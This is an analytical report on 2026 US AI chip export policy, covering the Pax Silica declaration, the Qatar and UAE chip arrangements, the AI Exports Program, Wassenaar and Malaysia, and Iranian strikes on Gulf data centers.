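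That day, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed twenty member countries and the European Union:

- **Americas:** Argentina, Costa Rica, United States
- **Europe:** Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom, and the EU itself
- **Middle East:** Israel, Qatar, UAE
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea

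Taiwan is not on the list, despite TSMC's factories there, and neither is Malaysia. Thirty-five countries signed a separate declaration that week in favor of pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation, but it contains no commitment about hardware.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long. Its signatories "recognize", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". The word "shall" does not appear, and the text contains no quota, deadline, budget or procedure for settling disputes. The signatories favor supply chain partnerships in everything from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity. These are familiar American complaints about China, which the declaration does not name.

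The text does not use the phrase "export controls" either. The closest passage is about cooperation on enforcing the signatories' "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, and the word "respective" leaves each government with its own rules. The text does not require India or Japan to adopt the American performance thresholds or the headquarters test.

Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the Pax Silica document as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies and serves mainly as a signal to the rest of the world. The document's wording supports that view. The United States already had export controls, investment restrictions and mining agreements with many of the participating countries, and Pax Silica grouped them under one name.

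### What members receive

The signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, including chips. The declaration does not specify how many chips a member should receive or how quickly, and it does not exempt anyone from licensing.

Singapore's case shows that the promise gives little protection. Singapore was a founding signatory, and in November 2026 it also signed a follow-up agreement, which Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* identifies as the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses for most AI chips going there.

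Ten countries, half of those in Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The EU is not among them. The partners agreed to treat the protection of critical supply chains as "a shared endeavour", according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). Customs officers therefore have no new rules to enforce yet, though the working groups could eventually produce common rules on diversion.

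In August 2026 the State Department said it wanted to commit up to $50 million, a small sum by the standards of AI infrastructure, to a system of digital credentials that would speed trusted shipments of chips, minerals and other AI goods through customs. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that a pilot would start with Panama's ports and customs agencies. About 3% of the world's maritime trade passes through the Panama Canal. The pilot will probably do more for minerals and heavy equipment than for AI chips, which are light and expensive and usually travel by air.

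Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed fund of $250 million and raises the question of how the government will finance and monitor it. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the whole fund would buy about 6,700 chips. The fund could help pay for a refinery or a port project, but a large AI data center costs billions.

### Physical defense

Critics have objected that Pax Silica ignores the physical defense of the infrastructure it promotes. The declaration's text supports this objection, since it does not mention war, attack, air defense, backup sites or the repair of damaged facilities, although the signatories "seek to build and deploy" data centers together.

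The Pax Silica declaration comes closest to addressing war when it refers to protecting critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". That passage is about enforcing rules on technology and investment. Its wording would also cover an army capturing a data center, but not a missile strike that destroyed one, because the attacker would not have to gain access or control. The signatories also intend to strengthen "economic and national security cooperation", which leaves room for later work on defense but doesn't commit them to it.

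The omission matters more because the signatories include Israel, Qatar, the UAE and South Korea, all within reach of a hostile neighbor's weapons. An agreement that encourages data centers there could put more compute at risk. The signatories could also have used the agreement to agree on spare capacity in safer member countries, such as Finland, India and Australia.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Some bilateral agreements are far more specific. On November 23, 2026, the US Department of Commerce announced a commitment to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar.

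If all 300,000 chips were H100s, they would need about 420 megawatts, and QAI's share alone would have twice the total processing performance that the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed for a whole country. The chips will probably be newer. The department values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", and even $20 billion would be about $67,000 per chip, which suggests the price covers the latest processors and their servers. If they were GB300s, QAI's share would be more than seven times the old cap.

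Qatar is still in Country Group D, so its companies need licenses. Because of the agreement, they know in advance that Washington intends to grant those licenses, up to a specified number. A company can plan a power supply and a building around that, which it cannot do based on the Pax Silica Declaration.

The agreement's conditions on physical access, remote access and customer screening guard against thieves, hackers and Chinese tenants, and BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement includes no requirement to harden buildings or keep a backup abroad, although Iran had fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar in June 2025.

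### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program supports companies that sell American AI technology abroad. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025, and the Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program. A consortium of companies combines chips or other hardware, data services, AI models, cybersecurity and applications into a complete package, and the US government helps sell it.

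The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) opened the first round in April. According to the US Department of Commerce, a "pre-set" consortium offers a complete package to any suitable foreign buyer on a continuing basis, while an "on-demand" consortium forms for one deal and needs only the parts that deal requires.

Officials judge a package partly on whether it advances the executive order's goals, how it handles export control and end-use risks, and how good its cybersecurity is, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. None of these criteria covers the risk that someone will bomb the buyer's data center. Commerce consults other agencies, and the Secretary makes the decision. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the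 International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

The US Commerce Department approved the first 33 AI export packages on November 16. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the consortia behind these packages, and several lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that applications for on-demand deals opened on November 30.

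American diplomats will offer foreign governments and companies a "menu" of the approved packages. The consortia get priority in export license reviews and are referred to federal lenders. Pillsbury gives the example of ExportAI, a financing initiative launched in May 2026 by the Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender. Cheap credit could determine whether a poorer country can afford a data center.

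Priority in the licensing queue has limited value because it matters only where a sale needs a license, as in Qatar but not Germany. It speeds up the decision without changing the standard officials apply. The November rule made priority somewhat more valuable by extending the license requirement to five more countries.

An approved package also may not move any chips. IANS points out that selection brings government support but no export contract. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on its existing cloud architecture and consists largely of software for managing data and running AI agents. A foreign ministry could buy it without a new data center being built in its country.

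Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the program could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. They wanted the administration to use the program for economic statecraft. The first selection does little to address their concern, since Microsoft and IBM already sell almost everywhere. Financing a buyer that private lenders had turned down would be better evidence that the program makes new deals possible.

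### The draft rule that tied chips to investment

In early 2026 the administration considered putting the terms of such bargains into a general regulation. It sent a draft, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", to other agencies for review in late February. The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

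The requirements grew with the size of the order. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give Washington assurances, according to EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. For 200,000 chips or more, Freifeld (2026) reported, officials considered requiring the foreign country to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. These were probably promises to keep the chips from thieves and from China, rather than promises to defend someone, which is the usual meaning of "security guarantee" in diplomacy.

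The investment condition would have put chips in two places, by allowing a large site abroad and paying for compute in the United States. The compute in the United States could have given the buyer some protection in a war if the buyer had the right to use it when its own chips went offline. Nothing in the reports suggests that officials intended this.

As the press described it, the draft also set its thresholds in numbers of chips, so unlike the AI Diffusion Rule's caps, they would have allowed more computing power with each faster generation of chips.

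Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026 without giving a reason. A US official said it "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. A week earlier, Commerce had promised that its new rules would not resemble the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people who knew the draft thought it also looked quite burdensome.

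The condition that chips be exchanged for investment has not returned as a regulation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not mention it in its summary of the November rule. The idea still appears in bilateral diplomacy. The Commerce Department's announcement on Qatar refers to a 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States, but does not make the chips conditional on any particular sum.

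### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments had coordinated export controls for decades before Pax Silica. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM, in which any member could block another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. COCOM ended in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia.

Wassenaar's members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a license. The commitments are political, as in Pax Silica, and no treaty enforces them. Unlike Pax Silica, Wassenaar has precise technical entries that customs officers and courts can apply once they are in national law.

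The Wassenaar list has affected where chips can be made. It covers extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. This gave the Netherlands a legal basis for requiring an export license before 2019, when it held back a machine bound for China under American pressure. Without these machines, Chinese factories have struggled to make chips that compete with Nvidia's.

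Wassenaar has done much less about AI chips. Its list covers fast computers, but measures their speed on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientists use for physical simulations. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, roughly a fifteenth of its speed on the 16-bit numbers common in AI, and the GB300 is slower than the H100 at 64 bits. The United States controls AI chips unilaterally, under entry 3A090. Adding that entry to the Wassenaar list would require Russia's consent, which is unlikely while Russia is a target of the controls.

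The United States has instead turned to smaller groups of countries, for example by coordinating with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking machines. Pax Silica is another such group. Seven of its twenty countries are outside Wassenaar: Costa Rica, Israel, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. It includes Gulf states that buy many chips and leaves out Russia, but so far it has no control list for its members to adopt.

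### Malaysia's trade agreement

A trade agreement can make lower tariffs conditional on cooperation with export controls. Malaysia accepted such a condition in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade that it signed with the United States on October 26, 2025. It agreed to align with unilateral American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them by supplying what American companies may not. This commitment is worded as a legal obligation, whereas Pax Silica members say only that they "understand the importance" of cooperation.

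The clause could reach further than American law does. BIS can punish a Malaysian company for mishandling an Nvidia chip, but it has less power over products without American technology. If Malaysia copied the controls into its own law, its customs officers could stop those products too. But Malaysia would then have to follow decisions that Washington makes alone and can change overnight.

There is little sign that the clause has changed much in practice. Malaysia introduced its permit rule for outgoing AI chips three months before the agreement, although the government may have adopted it partly to help the negotiations. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court weakened the agreement by striking down the emergency tariffs behind it. More than a year after signing, Malaysia still had no list of its chip importers.

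### Whether the agreements have moved any chips

If Pax Silica influenced where chips went, its members should have had easier access to them than other countries. The table compares membership in June 2026 with whether, based on the country lists, a local company with no Chinese parent or customers needed a license for H100s that December.

| Destination | In Pax Silica? | In Wassenaar? | License for H100s? |
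|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qatar | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Portugal | No | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | No | No | No |
| Malaysia | No | No | Yes |

Membership in Pax Silica does not predict access to AI chips. Three members need licenses, while Portugal and Taiwan, which are not members, do not. Malaysia is an even better counterexample, because its data center boom happened without membership. Cheap land and power, closeness to Singapore, and Chinese demand contributed more to the boom than signing a declaration could have.

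The UAE is the only member in the table whose treatment clearly improved during 2026, but it had been negotiating with the United States over chips since well before Pax Silica existed. The US Commerce Department likewise traces its agreement with Qatar to President Trump's visit in May 2025, seven months before the first countries signed the Pax Silica declaration.

It is too early to rule out a later effect. A large data center takes a year or more to build, and Commerce approved its first export packages only in November 2026. Neither the governments nor the companies have published a count of chips installed because of Pax Silica or the exports program.

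The Qatar agreement is the most likely to produce such a count, because it names a quantity, two groups of recipients and an end date. But the authorization for 300,000 chips sets a maximum, and Qatar or its American partners may order fewer. It would also be hard to tell how many of the chips that arrived were there because of the agreement, since Qatari companies could already apply for licenses and American cloud companies might have built data centers in the Gulf anyway.

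## The United Arab Emirates, from individual licenses to license-free access

Qatar's companies still need BIS's permission to import AI chips. In the UAE, recipients on a short list have not needed it since July 2026 and face no limit on quantity. Less than three years earlier, every large order for the UAE required a separate request to Washington.

### Licenses and Microsoft's assurances

The UAE's licensing troubles began by August 2023, when Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to get licenses for some A100 and H100 sales to parts of the Middle East. That October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule for Group D:4, which includes the UAE. The formal policy was to presume approval of license applications, but officials moved slowly because of the UAE's links with China, especially G42's.

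G42 is Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance. In December 2023, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware.

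Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding security contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. It committed them to standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export compliance and customer vetting. G42 also agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations as part of the deal.

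This gave Washington a second way to influence G42. Microsoft had reason to police its partner, because BIS could refuse Microsoft's next license if something went wrong. But the companies did not publish the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which customers it excluded or how anyone confirmed that the Huawei equipment was gone. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a Just Security analysis of the UAE's treatment, describes unease at the State Department that continued after the Trump administration took office, and suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may explain it.

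Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more that September. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so if Microsoft converted by TPP, the two amounts together equal roughly 26,000 H100s. These chips were for Microsoft's own data centers, whereas G42 wanted chips that it would own.

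### The 5-gigawatt campus

On May 15, 2025, two days after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for an AI campus with 5 gigawatts of power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the "largest such deployment outside of the US". Construction would begin with a 1-gigawatt data center. G42 would lead a consortium with American partners to build and invest in the infrastructure. American companies would operate data centers there and sell cloud services across the region.

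A week later the companies named the first gigawatt Stargate UAE. G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. In October 2026, G42 still expected to have the first 200 megawatts running that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). G42's chief, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, which means much of the campus's compute would serve customers in other countries.

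Neither government published how the chips would be divided. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Just Security uses a ratio of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At that ratio, three years of such imports would need about 4.3 gigawatts, so the reported quantities fit the planned campus.

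Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the split left most of the compute under American control, but the quantities were much larger. One year's American share alone, 400,000 Blackwell chips, has about 30 times the TPP that the old rule's basic cap would have allowed the UAE over three years.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. For the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, Emirati money would have to support another gigawatt in America. Public descriptions of this promise cover the size of the investment but include no right for Emirati users to use the American data centers if their own chips go offline. The investment is therefore more a condition of access to chips than a way to secure backup computing.

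### The November 2025 licenses

The May agreement did not change the EAR, and for six months G42 received no license. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, or the equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Just Security reports that Commerce had first pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

By TPP, 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors equal about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. But the approval was small compared with the two companies' ambitions. G42's allowance was about a third of what the reported agreement would have given it in a single year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 chips over three years. Even the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power about 70,000 Blackwell chips, twice G42's allowance.

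Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to both approvals but did not publish the detailed terms. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) gives some idea of them, reporting that certain UAE companies built compliance systems to meet stricter American standards on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. According to Just Security, the licenses also limited remote access from China.

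Few of these chips can be traced to a data center from public information. Humain received at least some in December 2025. Just Security found that only a "first batch" had reached G42 before July 2026, and nobody has said how many chips it contained. So for most of the time G42 had a license, delivery was what limited how many chips it had.

### What changed in July 2026

BIS changed the UAE's export-control status on July 10, 2026. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, makes separate changes for goods in general and for AI chips, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating those changes as one.

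For goods in general, BIS removed the UAE from Groups D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which covers missiles. It added the UAE to Group A:5, alongside Japan and Germany. More license exceptions now apply to shipments there. Before July, for example, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at a trade fair in the UAE. BIS also lifted restrictions on American support for Emirati missile and drone programs.

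Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), the most valuable of these exceptions, lets companies ship certain military, satellite and energy goods without individual licenses if they meet certification and record-keeping conditions. The exception covers other A:5 countries as a whole, but in the UAE it covers only recipients that BIS has approved by name. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* links this restriction to the UAE's unusual position as an A:5 country that belongs to none of the four international export control regimes, which include the Wassenaar Arrangement.

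On its own, the UAE's move from D:4 to A:5 would have let almost every buyer there get AI chips without a license. BIS prevented this by announcing that it would keep enforcing the license requirement for the UAE. For the most powerful chips (entry 3A090.a), it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it had refused to enforce anywhere else for more than a year. For the weaker chips (3A090.b), it added the UAE to the regulation by name.

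BIS then exempted the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | STA for other goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No license | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | None |
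| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company (not on the list) | License, with favorable review | No | Not applicable |
| Any other company | License | No | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the "ultimate consignee", meaning the party that finally receives the chips, and every end user are on the list, though purchasers and intermediaries need not be. Stargate UAE meets this condition because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all listed. If G42 ordered 5,000 chips for Abu Dhabi's state oil company to own and run, the shipment would need a license, because the approval granted to the government does not cover state-owned corporations. If the oil company only rented computing time from G42, it would probably not count as an end user under BIS's long-standing view of cloud services.

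The American companies' approval covers their subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one subsidiary. Khazna, the G42 affiliate building Stargate UAE, would therefore probably need its own approval to receive chips.

Any other company can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS judges each application on American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance.

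### How open the access is

Just Security describes G42 and the Emirati government as having "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. Morgan Lewis writes that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE". The rule text supports both descriptions, because it gives this access to the companies on the list but does not generally ease exports to anyone else in the country.

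A listed recipient can import any number of chips of any generation. The supplement contains no quota, no reporting duty for AI chips, and none of the security conditions from the November 2025 licenses. G42 could legally order a million GB300s, although it would need the money and electricity, and Nvidia would have to supply them. Chips imported under the older licenses probably remain subject to those licenses' conditions.

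Little changed in July for unlisted Emirati banks and universities, or for American companies outside the eight, such as Anthropic. Just Security overstates the exemption when it writes that "state-backed Emirati companies like G42" can now buy millions of chips, since it covers G42 and Core42 but not state-owned companies as a class. The comparison with NATO allies also needs qualifying, because an Emirati company must be on a BIS list of approved companies or get a license, and BIS keeps no such list for Germany.

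The listed recipients include the companies that build nearly all the large data centers in the UAE, so most of the compute planned for the country no longer depends on BIS's permission. The effect is therefore larger than one would guess from the number of recipients, or from BIS's estimate that the whole rule would save about 50 license applications a year.

Covington (2026) explains that a place on the list does not override Part 744 of the EAR, the rules on end uses and end users. The headquarters test still applies, and sellers also need a license if they know that the chips will train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

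### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says the two companies must become American by then or apply for approval again. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define "become U.S. companies". A majority of American shareholders might be enough, or BIS might require an American headquarters.

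Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. A Chinese news report from September, Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), described early talks about bringing in an American company as majority shareholder or creating a new entity in the United States. G42 had not made a final decision.

The deadline restores some of the leverage that Washington gave up with the licenses, but that leverage is strongest before the chips arrive. The rule does not require G42 to return any chips in April 2027, so G42 has a reason to import as many as it can before then. G42 could also gain outside the UAE if its ultimate parent were in the United States, because it would then qualify for the November rule's exemption for American companies in the five diversion-risk countries.

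### Washington's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gave the UAE's military partnership with the United States as the main reason for easing the controls. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. BIS also credited the UAE with supporting American interests in "Operation Epic Fury", the US military operation against Iran in 2026.

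BIS next gave economic reasons, calling the UAE the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and valuing Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The UAE had also reaffirmed its promise of matching data center investment. On diversion, BIS expressed confidence in the UAE's export controls and pointed to the export control officer it keeps in the country. One officer can visit a handful of large sites, but the UAE is also a busy reexport hub, with far more companies than one person can check.

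BIS therefore treated the war as a reason to send the UAE more chips, rewarding the country for its part in the fighting. BIS did not discuss whether the same fighting made the UAE a worse place for the hardware. Iran had already begun striking Gulf data centers in 2026, and it resumed the strikes within days of the announcement.

### Objections and replies

Just Security's most specific objection in July was that listed companies could import new chips and rent them to a Chinese company without BIS's limits on remote access, provided they did not know of a prohibited military or weapons use. BIS had set those limits as conditions on individual licenses, which listed companies no longer needed. American officials would also receive less information about who was using the chips, which could make it harder to protect the weights of advanced models from theft.

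Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, disputes this account. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that he called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the new status will improve security. Al Kaissi runs one of the two Emirati companies on the list, so his assurance needs outside support. G42's compliance systems are some evidence for his view, since a company that has already paid for them may well keep using them, though it would no longer be required to.

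The Trump family's business ties raise a different problem. According to Just Security, the November 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX. In 2025, MGX used a digital currency issued by the same cryptocurrency company to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance.

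The White House has denied that the president has conflicts of interest and says his children manage his business assets. The sequence of events does not prove that the investment secured the chips. The administration had other motives for a deal, including Emirati investment and help against Iran, and officials held back G42's chips for months. But BIS did not explain why it picked G42, Core42 and MGX for special treatment when other Emirati companies had to apply, and published criteria would have made it easier to test whether the investment influenced that choice.

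Just Security also argues that Washington got little in return, with no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. The matching investment would be a return if it happens, though the UAE had already promised it in 2025. The promised change in G42's ownership could be worth more, because it would give the US government more authority over the company.

The administration does not appear to have replied publicly to the objection about building within range of Iranian weapons. It could argue that the companies carry the financial risk and can judge it for themselves. That argument would be reasonable for a retailer's website, but it is weaker for compute that the two governments present as strategic and that the rule lets the armed forces, and the companies that work with them, rely on without a backup elsewhere. In July, satellite images suggested that work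 on the Stargate campus was continuing.

### The UAE after the November 2026 rule

The November rule on remote access addressed part of the objection about China, though it did not add the UAE to the diversion-risk countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new control in Part 744, so being on the July list does not override it. G42 and Microsoft therefore need a license to rent more than about 200 GB300 processors in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company for any use other than recommender systems.

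If G42 had all 35,000 chips from its November 2025 license, it could rent less than 0.6% of them to a Chinese company before needing permission. For large customers, the gap that opened in July therefore lasted a little over four months, apart from the grace period for existing leases. The rule does not restore the regular reports that the earlier licenses required, so BIS still depends on G42 to recognize a Chinese customer and apply for permission.

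The November rule also left it unclear whether companies not listed in Supplement No. 8 need a license. In July, BIS had based the UAE's license requirement for the most powerful chips on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it has now rescinded. The groups and countries that Morrison Foerster lists under the restored requirement no longer include the UAE. On that reading, even an unlisted company could bring H100s into Abu Dhabi without a license.

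BIS probably did not intend this. The July text still includes the UAE in the license requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips, and it would make no sense to require a license for those but not for an H100. Supplement No. 8 would also lose most of its purpose for AI chips. An unlisted company would be wise to ask BIS before importing, and BIS could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

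### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain are still in D:4, so AI chips going there need a license even if the recipient is an American company. Microsoft, for example, needs a license to send H100s to a data center in Riyadh, but not to its data center in Abu Dhabi.

Saudi Arabia has the clearest grievance. Its company Humain and the UAE's G42 received the same allowance in November 2025, but eight months later only Humain still had a limit. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and others in the Gulf to ask for the UAE's terms. Israel has less to gain on AI chips because it is already exempt from the destination-based requirement.

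Commerce's November 2026 agreement with Qatar set a maximum number of chips and kept the license requirement. It was the first test of Morgan Lewis's expectation that the UAE rule would become the template for other Gulf states, and it did not follow that template. The agreement gives Qatar a more predictable supply than Saudi Arabia has, but Washington can still attach conditions to each shipment.

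Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the region and Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, yet neither has the UAE's status, so military partnership does not explain these differences. The UAE's larger AI project and the larger sums it promised to American data centers probably mattered more. Its advantage may not last, because BIS granted it by regulation and, as Squire Patton Boggs points out, can revise it quickly.

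Amazon has data centers in both Bahrain and the UAE. It can add any number of AI chips in the UAE, but it must apply to BIS to add them in Bahrain. Both countries are within range of Iranian missiles, and Iran has hit Amazon's sites in both.

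## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by striking Gulf states that host American bases. By March 2, Iranian drones had damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. In September, AWS told customers that it could not recover some of the data they had stored there.

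### The first strikes

AWS's problems in the UAE began at 4:51 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, late afternoon in the UAE, according to Pingoru's *Alkira incident* (2026), the log of a networking company that runs on AWS. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, puts the strikes before sunrise, but AWS's own record is better evidence of when the machines failed. Errors in Bahrain started about 17 hours later, on the morning of March 2, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which reproduces AWS's timestamped status posts.

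The Stack reported that AWS took nearly 36 hours after first reporting disruption to say that drones were responsible. AWS had initially reported a power problem and said that falling "objects" had started a fire at one UAE site, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. It later said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that another had hit close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage in some places.

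### Threats, a second loss in Bahrain and the July attack

Around March 11, Iran's Tasnim news agency, which has ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), published a list of "new targets" in the region. The IRGC is the branch of Iran's armed forces that carried out the later attack on Bahrain. The list named 29 targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran's crosshairs* (2026) reported that it covered sites linked to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Many were not data centers. The targets in Tel Aviv included offices of Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft and an Nvidia engineering center, Euronews (2026) reported.

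On March 31 the IRGC separately threatened 18 companies. It accused American technology firms of helping to track Iranians whom the United States and Israel then killed, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that G42 was also among the 18.

Three days later an IRGC general published a video that showed the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi from above and threatened its "complete and utter annihilation" (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Iran threatened to strike if President Trump carried out his own threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

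Meanwhile, AWS lost the rest of its Bahrain operation. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) reported trouble in a second group of Bahrain data centers on March 24, though AWS dates their loss to April. On April 30, AWS announced that its Bahrain region was unavailable and that repairs there and in the UAE would take several months.

Qatar and Pakistan brokered a deal in June that briefly halted the fighting between the United States and Iran. On June 28 the two sides had to agree again to stop attacking each other, according to The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026). By mid-July the United States was bombing Iran every night. On July 21, eleven days after Washington eased controls on chip exports to the UAE, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran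 claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran called this retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant.

In its final assessment on September 15, AWS said it was "unable to restore access" to any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one part of its UAE operation (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

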